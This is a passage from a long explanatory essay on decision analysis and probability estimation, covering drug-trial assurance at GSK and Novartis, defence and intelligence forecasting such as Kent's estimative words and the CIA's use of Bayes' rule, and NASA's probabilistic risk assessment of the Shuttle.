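| 3 points | 99.8% | 10% | 10.0% |
| **Assurance** | | | **57%** |

In practice the belief is a smooth curve, and the analyst averages over it with a Monte Carlo simulation of perhaps a million trials.

Companies often run two phase 3 trials and need both to succeed. If the drug in the first example works, each trial has a 90% chance of success, so the chance that both succeed is 0.6 × 0.81, or about 0.49. Multiplying 0.55 by 0.55 would give 0.30, which is too low because both trials test the same drug.

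Best also describes a cancer drug that did well in phase 2. Its hazard ratio, the rate of bad outcomes on the drug divided by the rate on placebo, was 0.75, though the trial was small and the 95% interval ran from 0.46 to 1.23. The phase 3 trial had 90% power to detect a ratio of 0.78. The assurance based on the phase 2 data alone was 68%. The phase 3 trial then found a ratio of 1.02, which is no benefit. There are reasons to think 68% was too high. The patients in phase 3 may differ from those in phase 2, and companies take forward the drugs with the best phase 2 results, some of which were due to luck.

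### Eliciting beliefs at GSK

In 2014 GSK began to elicit its experts' beliefs formally. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (Dallow, Best and Montague, 2017) describes the protocol, known as SHELF, which comes from the University of Sheffield. Experts train for about an hour and read the same dossier of evidence. Each then gives a probability distribution for the drug's true effect without seeing the others' answers, usually by stacking chips into a histogram. They compare and explain their answers, then try to agree on what a "Rational Independent Observer" who had listened to the discussion would believe, though no one has to give up a personal opinion. The session takes about half a day and needs two facilitators, one to lead it and one to record it and run the software.

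The main danger is that experts will be too optimistic, because many of the people who know most about a drug work on the project or treat patients who need it. GSK's facilitators show the experts how often drugs at the same stage have succeeded. They may also ask separately for the chance that the drug has any effect and for how well it works if it does. Best reports that, for one rare disease in which earlier drugs had failed, the experts' consensus was a 25% chance that the new drug worked. Individual answers ranged from 10% to 40%.

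Eliciting experts' judgments often changed how GSK ran a trial. For a combination drug for rhinitis (inflammation of the nose), a statistical model gave an assurance, or probability of success, of about 80%, while the consensus of six experts gave about 55%. The team then favoured staggering its two phase 3 trials to avoid paying for both at once. Dallow and colleagues call the 80% over-optimistic, but they base this on the experts' forecast, not on a trial result.

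Another panel disagreed about how patients on placebo would fare in a trial for a rare disease. One doctor suspected that colleagues would reduce patients' existing medicine so that they had enough flare-ups to qualify for the trial, then restore it. These patients would do well even on placebo, which would make it hard to show a benefit from the drug. Another doctor expected the trial sites to enrol the intended patients. The panel kept two distributions, and the team gave its investment board the assurance under each. The team also reworded the entry criteria to reduce this risk. I doubt a statistical model would have found that problem.

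Members of a third panel disagreed about how many patients would respond to the standard treatment. The facilitator discovered that some were thinking of newly diagnosed patients and others of patients for whom that treatment had already failed. The clairvoyance test is meant to catch this kind of confusion.

GSK kept using the method. Best counted 13 elicitations in 2015, Dallow and colleagues counted more than 30 by the end of 2016, and a later tutorial at PAGE, a European meeting on modelling in drug development, counted more than 60. Stylianou and colleagues, several of whom worked at GSK, wrote in 2022 that the company regularly applied assurance to its research projects. *Concept and application of the probability of pharmacological success (PoPS)* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proposed a related probability for earlier decisions, the chance that most patients can get enough of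 the drug's effect while few are exposed to a safety risk. These accounts come largely from people involved in the work, and they don't show that GSK's drugs did better.

GSK also took the method outside the company. Stylianou and colleagues used it to decide whether to test sunflower oil on the skin of very small premature babies in Kenya, where about half of such babies die. They decided beforehand that a significant fall in deaths of at least 15% would mean "go", a fall of less than 10% would mean "stop", and anything between would need more thought. The experts estimated a 66% chance that the oil had some benefit and, if it did, that it would reduce deaths by between 1% and 50%. A million simulated trials gave a 47% chance of "go".

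The simulation added very little to the experts' answers. It treated every value between 1% and 50% as equally likely, so about 71% of the range lay above the 15% line, and 0.66 × 0.71 is already 0.47. Running a million trials could not correct an error in the experts' 66% figure.

### A test at Novartis

Novartis tried its own version on fevipiprant, an asthma drug, and could soon compare the forecast with the results. *Eliciting judgements about dependent quantities of interest*, by Holzhauer, Hampson and colleagues, describes a four-hour workshop in July 2019 with five of the company's experts, two of whom worked on the drug. The phase 3 trials were almost finished, but nobody at the workshop knew the results.

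The phase 2 trials had not measured asthma attacks, the main outcome in phase 3, but they had shown that the drug reduced a type of white blood cell in patients' phlegm. The experts estimated how much a given fall in those cells would reduce attacks, and how much the drug would improve breathing. Novartis would count the drug as a success only if it won regulators' approval, cut attacks by at least 40%, and improved a standard measure of breathing by at least 120 millilitres.

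The probability of success was 4%. It was 46% with a looser target, which required a 30% cut in attacks and set no requirement for breathing. The drug and the experts were the same in both calculations, so a board needs to know how success was defined, as well as its probability, before it makes a decision.

The phase 3 trials failed, and Novartis did not seek approval for asthma. One failure is weak support for a 4% forecast. Stronger support is that the experts had almost ruled out the target for breathing, as the trials then did. Holzhauer and colleagues warn against making too much of one example. Novartis had decided to start phase 3 four years earlier, with a higher estimate, before some of the 2019 experts' evidence existed.

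Novartis has since adopted the framework, and recommends elicitation before the decisive trials when there is little direct evidence. It tells teams that the probability alone will not decide their funding, because cost, the market and patients' needs also count. The company has looked for less subjective estimates too. *Predicting drug approvals* (Siah, Kelley et al., 2021) describes an internal contest in which more than 50 teams built machine-learning models to predict which drugs would win approval.

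### Why companies keep failing drugs alive

No company in these cases stopped a drug because of an elicited probability. GSK dropped its phase 3 plans for the drug with the 25% estimate after the phase 2 trial was negative, and Novartis stopped developing fevipiprant for asthma after phase 3.

Peck, Lendrem and colleagues (2015) argue in *Why is it hard to terminate failing projects in pharmaceutical R&D?* that the main obstacles to stopping a failing project are behavioural, cultural and organisational. Staff want their project to progress, and companies set targets for the number of projects that reach the next phase, which people can meet by advancing weak ones. They want companies to reward good decisions instead of good outcomes, count stopping an unmarketable drug as a success, and show staff what the money could have done elsewhere. Their diagnosis is plausible, but the paper is a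 two-page commentary and doesn't measure how common the problem is.

In the example at the start of this section, suppose the company continues to phase 3 with a third of the drugs that fail phase 2, and all of them fail again. That would cost an average of $28m for every drug that starts phase 1, slightly more than the $27m the project was worth. A company could estimate every probability correctly and still lose all the value of its research by not acting on its estimates.

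Companies that stop drugs sooner may also stop some that would have succeeded. A Chinese industry commentary, reposted by ipsvirus (2015) as *终止新药研发项目为何如此困难?*, objected that people talk about killing the losers as if they were easy to recognize. According to the commentary, statins showed no effect in their first animal model and Prozac failed its first phase 2 trial. Both became hugely successful. On expected value, a drug with a small chance of enormous sales may deserve another trial, but any project team can make that argument for its own drug.

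AstraZeneca reviewed its own failures and reorganised its research in response. It now asks whether each project has the right biological target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential, according to *Recent Progress in European Advanced Therapy Medicinal Products and Beyond*. The company reported that the share of drugs getting from selection for development to the end of phase 3 rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016.

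This is the largest improvement in this section, and it is based on real successes, unlike SmithKline Beecham's $2.6bn, but it is hard to credit to any one change. *Six decades of evidence* notes that AstraZeneca also changed how it validated targets, modelled doses, chose patients and assessed safety, which had been behind more than half of its terminated projects. The 4% was also unusually low, so some recovery was likely anyway. Few drugs selected in 2012 could have finished phase 3 by 2016, so the 19% presumably combines the pass rates of different drugs at different stages. AstraZeneca's five questions are about getting better evidence on a drug, and answering them doesn't require anyone to state a probability.

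### What trial results and regulators add

A trial result changes beliefs far more than another discussion would. For the drug with a 0.6 chance of working, Bayes' rule raises the chance to 0.54 / 0.55, or 98%, if the trial succeeds, and lowers it to 0.06 / 0.45, or 13%, if the trial fails. Researchers also assign the patients at random, and the company has to say beforehand what would count as success. This makes it much harder, though not impossible, for a project team to explain away a failure.

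Doctors' beliefs need that check. In the 1980s researchers asked specialists to bet on whether neutron therapy would beat standard radiotherapy for pelvic cancer. *External data required timely response by the Trial Steering-Data Monitoring Committee* reports that the data matched the bets of a minority of them. The investigators themselves stopped the trial early. Britain's Medical Research Council, which had funded it, afterwards required a properly constituted monitoring committee for all its randomised trials, so that investigators would not judge alone whether to continue a trial.

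Regulators also limit the effect of a company's overconfidence, which can lead it to waste money on a trial but doesn't get the drug approved. At GSK, staff mostly used elicited beliefs to design trials and decide whether to fund them. The trials themselves had to succeed by conventional tests that ignored those beliefs. If a company wants to include prior beliefs in the analysis, the US Food and Drug Administration recommends fixing them before collecting data and justifying any later change, according to *The FDA's adoption of Bayesian methodology*.

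Trial results could also show whether the experts are calibrated. In Texas McCombs' *A Better Way to Make Risky Decisions*, Jim Dyer, a decision analyst at the University of Texas, says studies in drug companies have found that well-trained specialists predict success in each phase very accurately, but the interview gives no figures. Dallow and colleagues were more cautious in 2017, writing that GSK would need to compare the experts' forecasts with the results of many completed trials before it could judge how good the forecasts were. Even that comparison would leave out the drugs that GSK had stopped.

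## What became of decision analysis in defence and intelligence?

Oil companies find out what was under their wells and drug companies see their trial results, but armies and intelligence agencies often can't check their judgments this way. An army may never fire a weapon it buys, and it has no profit figure for comparing a radio with a truck. Intelligence analysts forecast wars and coups, which happen too rarely to show whether a 20% estimate was right. In the 1970s the US government funded a programme to bring decision analysis to both defence and intelligence. Defence staffs kept the scoring of what they valued but left out most of the probabilities. Intelligence agencies continued to use probabilities, expressed in words instead of numbers.

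### The defence agency's programme

In August 1972 the Pentagon's research agency, now known as DARPA, commissioned work on decision analysis from Decisions and Designs, a consulting firm in McLean, Virginia, according to the firm's *First Quarterly Technical Report* (1973). Over the next five years the agency also paid researchers at Stanford, Harvard, the University of Southern California and elsewhere. *Decision Theory Research* (Kelly and Peterson, 1975) describes models the firm built for the Panama Canal treaty negotiations, for National Security Council staff worried about Middle Eastern oil, and for officials deciding which computers the Soviet bloc could buy. The model of computer exports compared six policies, and the advice that went to the president agreed with its results.

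The same money paid for research that undermined part of the method. In April 1977 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky delivered a report, *Prospect Theory*, under a subcontract from Decisions and Designs. They had offered students and university staff hypothetical bets in Israeli pounds. Most preferred a certain 750 to a 95% chance of 850. Most also preferred a 50% chance of 850 to a 55% chance of 750. Under utility theory, the first choice means that 750 is worth more than 95% as much as 850, and the second means that it is worth less than 91% as much, so no utility curve can fit both.

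Kahneman and Tversky concluded that analysts could not safely infer people's utilities or probabilities from their choices between bets. This is a serious problem for utility curves like the ones Grayson drew for oil producers. It is a smaller problem for the probability wheel, which offers the same prize for either bet, so the distortion should largely cancel if people treat both kinds of uncertainty alike. Kahneman and Tversky thought their results made decision aids more necessary, since people's choices evidently depended on how a problem was worded.

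The firm ran its biggest field trial at the US European Command, where it gave the headquarters and its subordinate commands desktop computers with decision analysis software and sent people to help every six weeks or so. Officers built about 45 models in a year, and the command used the results of about half in its recommendations or studies, according to Decisions and Designs' *Advanced Decision Technology Program Annual Progress Report* (1977). One officer eventually found that laying out a problem was often enough to solve it without the computer. In many cases the staff spent most of their time thinking up options, then took the first acceptable one.

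The command asked for more, which suggests its officers found the software useful, though not that they made better decisions. Decisions and Designs admitted that there was "little objective evidence from real-world applications" that decision aids worked. In a paper for the programme, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff compared decision analysis to psychotherapy, writing that both had grown quickly on a coherent theory and anecdotes about clients they had helped.

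### Choosing what to buy

In weapons purchasing, the firm helped the military choose between bidders for an electronic warfare system. Its model broke the users' broad requirements into technical ones and scored each bid against them. The buyers used the scores to choose two contractors to build prototypes.

Its best-documented work was on the Marine Corps budget. *An Application of Cost-Benefit Analysis to the USMC Program Objectives Memorandum (POM)* (Buede and Peterson, 1977) describes how the Corps planned its purchases of new equipment for 1979 to 1983. The Corps expected to have $773m for items that would cost $1,351m. Eight headquarters sections, called sponsors, each brought a ranked list to a meeting and gave up the items at the bottom until the total fitted the budget.

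This wastes money, because a ranking by importance ignores cost. Buede and Peterson illustrate the point with ten imaginary items.

| Item | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit score | 100 | 99 | 95 | 90 | 87 | 83 | 70 | 70 | 60 | 55 |
| Cost ($m) | 16 | 36 | 56 | 9 | 30 | 20 | 35 | 26 | 2 | 1 |

A sponsor who bought from the top of the list got A, B and C, with a total score of 294, for $108m. For $104m he could have had A, D, E, F, H, I and J, with a total of 545. The analyst then asked whether he really thought the seven items were almost twice as valuable as the three. If he didn't, he changed his scores and looked at a new pair of bundles. Sponsors were usually satisfied after three or four rounds.

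Sponsors also manipulated their lists. *Cost-Benefit Analysis Applied to the Program Objectives Memorandum (POM)* (Buede and Ragland, 1978) describes the "gold watch" routine, in which a sponsor hides a pet project among the essentials that nobody questions and puts something vital up for debate. Other sponsors kept their information vague, or padded their lists with items they could concede later.

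The firm's solution was a panel of "honest brokers", officers from sections with nothing to buy, who scored one item from each sponsor on a common scale. Suppose a sponsor gives his best item 100 and a weak one 55, and the brokers think the weak one deserves 10. All his scores shrink in proportion, so his best item ends up with 18. Buede and Peterson call this a proper scoring rule, meaning one under which people do best by reporting what they believe. It isn't quite one, because a sponsor who guessed which item the brokers would pick could raise all his other scores by scoring that item too low. In the later version, the panel and the sponsors had to resolve such inconsistencies.

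The method contained no uncertain events or probabilities. It applied one part of decision analysis, the careful questioning of people about what they value, to a list. It spread quickly, and the Marine Corps and the Army had used it five times by late 1978. In the 1980s the Marine Corps still used the model for its equipment budget. The firm had also tried the method on the research budget in 1978, but committees set those priorities by judgement, without a model.

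In a planning manual issued a decade later, the Marine Corps (1991) told staff to protect a core of existing programmes, rank new proposals above that level, and merge the ranked lists. The manual also has a chapter on priorities and cost effectiveness. Some of this resembles the firm's method, but the sponsors had ranked their lists before the firm arrived, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the method survived as routine.

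Later military work mostly followed the same pattern of scoring options against several objectives. *Applications of Decision Analysis to the Military Systems Acquisition Process* covers the choice between bids for a light armoured vehicle and whether the Army or the Air Force should be responsible for the Patriot missile. In 2005 the Army scored its bases on 40 measures to decide which to close. Parnell and Bresnick report that an independent commission accepted 95% of the Army's recommendations, compared with 86% for all the defence agencies. The Army itself estimated that it would save $20.4bn over 20 years for a one-off cost of $12.8bn. The acceptance rate is better evidence than this estimate, but it measures how well the Army could defend its choices, which is a large part of what a public body wants from the method.

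### Decision conferences

The firm's other lasting product, now called the decision conference, came about by accident. Cameron Peterson, the firm's technical director, was expecting the head of Westinghouse's lift division and a few colleagues at a workshop, but about 20 managers came. Peterson worked with all of them for three days while the firm's staff wrote up the results each evening, and everyone left with a report they had agreed on. Phillips (2025) tells the story in *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* and describes how he and others developed the format.

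A facilitator asks the group what worries them, helps them list options and objectives, and types their scores and probabilities into a model that everyone can see. When two people disagree about a number, the facilitator tries both. Often the best option stays the same, so the group can agree on what to do without agreeing on the inputs. The facilitator never recommends an option. Phillips calls a model good enough when working on it no longer gives the participants new ideas.

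In 2005 a British government committee used a series of these meetings to decide what to do with the country's radioactive waste. Experts scored nine options on 26 criteria, which members of the public helped to weight. Deep burial came out ahead under every set of weights, and all nine committee members agreed on a solution for the first time. One member, a former chair of Greenpeace UK who had always opposed burial, told Phillips that he changed his mind "because all the other options are worse". The government accepted the advice in 2006 but had not chosen a site by 2025.

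Another group used a decision tree with probabilities. In August 2009 the European Medicines Agency had to decide whether to approve swine flu vaccines at the end of September, with incomplete trial data, or wait another month. Its experts estimated about 217,000 deaths and serious illnesses if it approved them in September and about 292,000 if it waited. Waiting would have been better only if the disease had more than an 84% chance of turning out to be moderate, and nobody present believed that. The agency approved the vaccines in September, and the pandemic was milder than feared. Researchers later linked one of the vaccines to narcolepsy in a small number of children, but the side effect was so rare that another month of trials would almost certainly have missed it.

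Phillips has worked in decision analysis for more than 50 years, and some of his claims for it are generous. He calls the firm's help with a 1978 agreement on oil tanker standards a notable success, and points out that the world had more than 750 tanker spills in the 1970s and only 17 in the 2020s. But the 2020s were only half over, and decades of later rules, better navigation and double hulls also reduced spills.

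### Kent's odds

Intelligence agencies were arguing about numbers long before the programme began. In 1951 the CIA's estimators wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked one of them, the former Yale historian Sherman Kent, what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled because he had thought the odds were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

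Kent told this story in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), along with his proposed remedy, a table that gave a range of odds to each of a few standard phrases. Some colleagues, whom he called poets, thought that language should stay flexible and that the table implied a precision nobody had. The agency never made the table binding.

### The CIA tries Bayes' rule

In the 1960s experimental psychologists found that people who receive new evidence change their minds less than Bayes' rule says they should. This suggested that analysts should judge each piece of evidence and a formula should combine their judgements. If the question is whether an attack is coming, for example, the analyst estimates a likelihood ratio for each report, which is how many times more probable the report would be if an attack were coming than if it weren't.

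Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% chance of an attack, or odds of 1 to 4. The analyst thinks a report of troop movements is three times as likely if an attack is coming as if one isn't, so the odds rise to 3 to 4, or 43%. Then the other side cancels some soldiers' leave and restores it, which the analyst thinks is half as likely if an attack is coming. The odds fall to 3 to 8, or 27%.

CIA staff wrote about the method in the agency's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*. Jack Zlotnick explained it, Charles Fisk in 1972 compared it with conventional estimates of the risk of war between China and the Soviet Union, and Nicholas Schweitzer in 1976 described its use on the Middle East. Decisions and Designs worked with CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency analysts on similar cases. In one, analysts made weekly forecasts of a North Vietnamese attack and plotted the logarithm of the odds, so that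 they could add the effect of each report instead of multiplying. Kelly and Peterson found that people with no experience of the method could learn it this way.

They also trained a division of the Defense Intelligence Agency to state probabilities, then compared its forecasts with events for 18 months. They describe the correlation as "exceedingly high" but give no figure. A high correlation also doesn't show that the forecasts were well calibrated, since analysts whose 90% forecasts came true half the time and whose 50% forecasts came true a quarter of the time would still show a high correlation.

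The agencies did not make Bayes' rule standard practice. The formula doesn't show whether two reports come from the same source. If the analyst above received the troop report through two channels and counted it twice, the calculated chance of an attack would rise from 20% to 69% instead of 43%. A week without unusual activity is also evidence, but it can be left out of the calculation because nobody writes a report about it.

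### The Israeli experiment

In early 1975 an Israeli team tried to give the foreign minister, Yigal Allon, probabilities he could use in an ongoing negotiation. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, was shuttling between Egypt and Israel to broker an agreement, and had passed on the CIA's view that failure would have dire consequences for the region. Israel's military intelligence broadly agreed, but it had failed to foresee the 1973 war, in which more than 2,300 Israeli soldiers died. Allon was sceptical and wanted his own analysis.

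The request went to Zvi Lanir, who ran a new research centre at the ministry. He brought in Kahneman, then a professor in Jerusalem and a believer in decision analysis. *An Experiment in Decision Analysis in Israel in 1975* (Lanir and Kahneman, 2006) describes their method. They thought it hopeless to ask politicians for utilities, so they asked experts how each outcome of the talks would change the chances of the events that leaders most feared or hoped for. They compared the result to a cockpit in which each dial shows the probability of one event and the pilot watches for changes.

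They defined five outcomes with the minister. The talks could succeed. They could fail, in the Americans' view, because of Egypt's demands about its own dispute with Israel, its demands on behalf of other Arab states, or Israeli rigidity. Or the United States could walk away early without blaming anyone.

Lanir's staff then listed events that might seriously worry a leader. They kept only those that passed the clairvoyance test, did not follow automatically from another event on the list, and might depend on the talks. That left 22, including all-out war with Syria and Egypt, Israel's expulsion from the UN, American recognition of the Palestine Liberation Organization, and regime change in Jordan.

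The 19 experts were ministry intelligence analysts, academics, and mid-level diplomats not involved in the talks. Over two days, graduate students interviewed each expert for about three hours, using an imaginary wheel of fortune to obtain the probabilities. The experts estimated each event's chance of happening before the end of 1975 if the talks succeeded and if they failed. They gave separate figures for the four kinds of failure only if these differed by more than 10%. They also ranked seven events by how likely each was to come first after a failure, and gave reasons for all their answers.

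The report was ready three or four days later and was less than 2,000 words long. The experts thought that 12 of the 22 events did not depend on the talks. Seven depended on whether the talks succeeded, and only three on why they failed, specifically on whether Israeli rigidity was the cause. The main danger of failure was a higher chance of war, though the chance would still not be high. The analysts, who had access to secret intelligence, gave much the same answers as the academics and the diplomats, and the hawks' answers were hard to tell from the doves'.

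Neither reader took much interest in the probabilities. When the ministry's director-general saw how much failure would raise the chance of war with Syria, he said, "10 percent increase? That is a small difference." If such a war had killed as many people as the 1973 war, a 10-point rise would mean an expected 230 deaths, a large number to weigh against a concession. Allon called the numbers "interesting", but what he valued was a few judgements and arguments that had surprised him and made him think harder.

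The talks broke down in March, and Washington blamed Israel. No war followed, and Egypt and Israel signed an agreement in September. None of the five outcomes allowed for talks that failed and then succeeded within the period the experts had to forecast.

Kahneman was struck by the readers' indifference to numbers and lost much of his faith that leaders would use decision analysis. He still preferred the short list of events to the usual essay. Lanir was more troubled that the experts had found it very hard to say how likely one event would be if another happened. But he was encouraged that they said the questions had forced them to rethink their views.

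Lanir and Kahneman had always known that the experts' probabilities were implausibly close to 50%, but when they reread the report three decades later, they found what they considered a worse flaw. The experts had said that failure would make war more likely but would not affect the chance of a regime falling in Jordan or Saudi Arabia, yet a war would surely have made those regimes less stable. Lanir and Kahneman concluded that the experts had unknowingly answered an easier question, whether failure would directly cause a regime to fall.

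The diagnosis is convincing, but the error may have been small. If failure raised the chance of war by 10 percentage points, and affected Jordan only through war, it could not have raised the chance of a coup there by more than 10 points. If the chance of a coup was 30% in a war and 5% otherwise, the increase would be 2.5 points, which an expert might well round to zero.

### A standard scale and a secret market

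The United States eventually adopted something like Kent's table. After the intelligence failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq's supposed weapons, the Director of National Intelligence issued a directive on analytic standards in 2007, and the 2015 version assigns a probability range to each term.

| Kent's phrase | His odds | 2015 term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take 6 | Almost certain | 95–99% |
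| | | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Probable | 75%, give or take 12 | Likely | 55–80% |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take 10 | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take 10 | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| | | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take 5 | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

Some officials also tried prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. DARPA planned a public market on Middle Eastern politics but cancelled it in July 2003, a day after two senators denounced it as betting on terrorism. In 2010 the intelligence agencies opened their own market on a classified network, where analysts traded with play money, much as employees did in some companies' internal markets.

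In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (2018), Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner compared a prediction market's prices with conventional intelligence reports on the same questions. The reports expressed likelihoods in words, so Stastny and Lehner asked analysts to read them and estimate the probabilities they implied. The market was more accurate. Some of its advantage may have come from these readers misjudging what the words meant, but anyone else using the reports would also have had to guess.

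The agencies still closed the market in 2020. Laura Resnick Samotin, Jeffrey Friedman and Michael Horowitz interviewed officials for *Obstacles to harnessing analytic innovations in foreign policy analysis* (2023) to find out why such platforms had never become part of regular reporting. The officials described bureaucratic politics, colleagues who didn't know what the platforms could do, and decision-makers with little interest in probabilities. In Jerusalem, Kahneman had noticed the same lack of interest in probabilities among decision-makers.

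### Do numbers give false precision?

Readers disagree about what vague words for probability mean. The handbook that Decisions and Designs wrote for the Pentagon in 1977 includes a test in which 23 NATO officers assigned percentages to phrases from intelligence reports. Their answers for a single phrase were often tens of points apart. Analysts usually object that a figure such as 65% claims more knowledge than anyone has about a foreign government's plans, but a vague word is only better if readers understand it in the same way.

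Official definitions of probability words do not ensure that readers understand them as intended. In *Improving communication of uncertainty in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por, 2009), volunteers read sentences from the panel's reports. Even with the definitions in front of them, they took "very likely", which the panel defines as above 90%, to mean a much lower probability. In a later study in 24 countries, readers came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence gave the numerical range beside the word.

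In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman and colleagues tested whether rounding discards useful information, using 888,328 forecasts from a tournament sponsored by the intelligence agencies' research arm. They rounded each forecast to the middle of the range for the matching term and scored it again. The forecasts became less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. Accuracy fell on ordinary questions as well as those with extreme probabilities, and on long-range forecasts as well as short-range ones.

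The arithmetic shows why the average loss from rounding was modest. A common measure of error is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For a calibrated forecaster who says 79%, the expected error is 0.166. Replacing 79% with 67.5%, the middle of "likely", adds 0.013, or about 8%. Rounding very low probabilities barely changes this measure, but it might matter to a decision-maker. Chances of 1% and 5% both count as "almost no chance", although a 5% chance of the same event means five times as many expected deaths.

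In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser gave national security professionals the same scenarios, with the chances stated in words for some and in numbers for others. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to wait for more information, the opposite of what the analysts feared. But when the professionals had to estimate the probabilities themselves, asking for numbers made them more overconfident, especially the weaker forecasters.

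Intelligence analysts can avoid overconfidence. One Canadian intelligence unit had its analysts attach numerical probabilities to their forecasts. David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 of these for *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014) and found them well calibrated. When the probabilities were off, the analysts had usually been underconfident, especially on the forecasts that mattered most to policy.

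## What happened when NASA and the nuclear industry put numbers on rare accidents?

An intelligence agency can score its analysts once they have made a few hundred forecasts, but reactor meltdowns are too rare to check estimates of their probability this way. If the chance of one is 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, a country with 100 reactors will wait 200 years on average for its first, and even that accident would be weak evidence about the estimate.

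Engineers estimate the chance of a rare accident from the chances of the smaller, more common failures that would have to combine to cause it. Probabilistic risk assessment, the method for combining these estimates, grew out of the American aerospace and missile programmes of the 1960s, according to NASA's guide to the subject.

### From small failures to a large one

Suppose a reactor's cooling system springs a small leak once in 100 years of operation. Either of two backup pumps can replace the lost water, and each fails to start 1 time in 100. If the pumps start, the operators misread their instruments and switch them off 1 time in 1,000. Without the pumps, the core melts. The containment building, a thick shell around the reactor, then fails to hold in the radiation 1 time in 10.

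An event tree follows these possibilities forward from the leak. It looks like a decision tree without the choices, and the analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path.

| Path | Calculation | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Leak, then both pumps fail | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Leak, pumps start, operators switch them off | 0.01 × 0.9999 × 0.001 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Core melts by either path | sum of the two | 1 in 91,000 |
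| Core melts and containment fails | sum × 0.1 | 1 in 910,000 |

The 1 in 100 chance of failure for each pump usually comes from a fault tree, which works backward from a failure to the combinations of problems, such as jammed valves and dead batteries, that could cause it.

An analyst who forgets the operators will underestimate the chance of a meltdown by a factor of 11. The calculation also assumes that the pumps fail independently. But a mechanic who services both could make the same mistake on each, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If a tenth of one pump's failures also happen to the other for the same reason, the chance of losing both rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000.

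### Apollo and the Shuttle

NASA tried probabilistic risk analysis early and gave it up. *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001) describes a very pessimistic early estimate. The figure usually quoted, from General Electric, put the chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home at less than 5%. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016) recounts that NASA's fault trees also produced numbers with very wide margins of error, and that the agency backed away from them.

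The Apollo estimate was badly wrong. Seven crews set out to land on the Moon, six landed, and all seven came home. If each had had a 5% chance of success, the odds of that record would have been about 1 in 10 million. Engineers may have fixed some of the weaknesses behind the estimate, but NASA still had good reason to distrust it. However, NASA replaced it with something worse.

In January 1986 a rubber seal failed in one of the Space Shuttle Challenger's booster rockets, and the Shuttle broke apart after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and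 expected to lose only one.

The gap was as wide for single parts. The manufacturer's engineers put the chance of a main engine failure at 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers at 1 in 300, their managers at 1 in 100,000, and an outside consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. NASA explained in a 1985 document that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

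A better estimate was available from the record of earlier rockets. The range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fair for a mature design and that great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. These rates are per rocket, and each Shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters. Estimating a risk from the record of similar cases is called reference-class forecasting. NASA's managers rejected the comparison, arguing that the other rockets had carried no people.

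NASA officials relied on the Shuttle's own flight record. Hot gas had eroded the booster seals on earlier flights, in one case to a depth of a third of the seal's radius. In a test, a seal had not failed until it was cut one radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that nobody understood them.

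By Bayes' rule, the Shuttle's 24 flights without losing a crew before the Challenger accident were only weak evidence for the managers' estimate. Such a record was almost certain if the managers were right, but it had a 79% chance even if the engineers were right. The loss of the next flight was 1,000 times more probable on the engineers' figure than on the managers'.

After the Challenger accident, engineers across NASA began to use numerical risk methods extensively, according to two of them, Safie and Fuller. A National Academies report urged the agency to express its confidence in the Shuttle as a curve showing how likely each possible failure rate was. Launches that carried plutonium, such as the Galileo probe to Jupiter, required risk studies in any case. NASA (2004) issued formal procedures for probabilistic risk assessment the year after it lost a second Shuttle, Columbia.

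Managers first used the Shuttle model to compare possible upgrades, such as a new auxiliary power unit. *Use of PRA in Shuttle Decision Making Process* describes how they later consulted it in flight readiness reviews and when deciding whether to fly to the Hubble telescope. By the last years of the programme it was too late for major design changes, and *Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment (SPRA) Iteration 3.2* proposed using the model to spot new dangers as they emerged.

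NASA's safety staff also applied the model to past flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* used 30 years of flight experience to estimate how dangerous the early missions had been. According to a news report on collectSPACE, the estimated chance of disaster was 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, which ended with the Challenger disaster.

Those figures may be too high. If they were right, NASA had about a 7% chance of getting through its first 24 flights without a loss. NASA may have been lucky, or the model may have overstated the early Shuttle's risk. Over the whole programme NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68, which is close to what the engineers estimated in 1986.

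### The Reactor Safety Study

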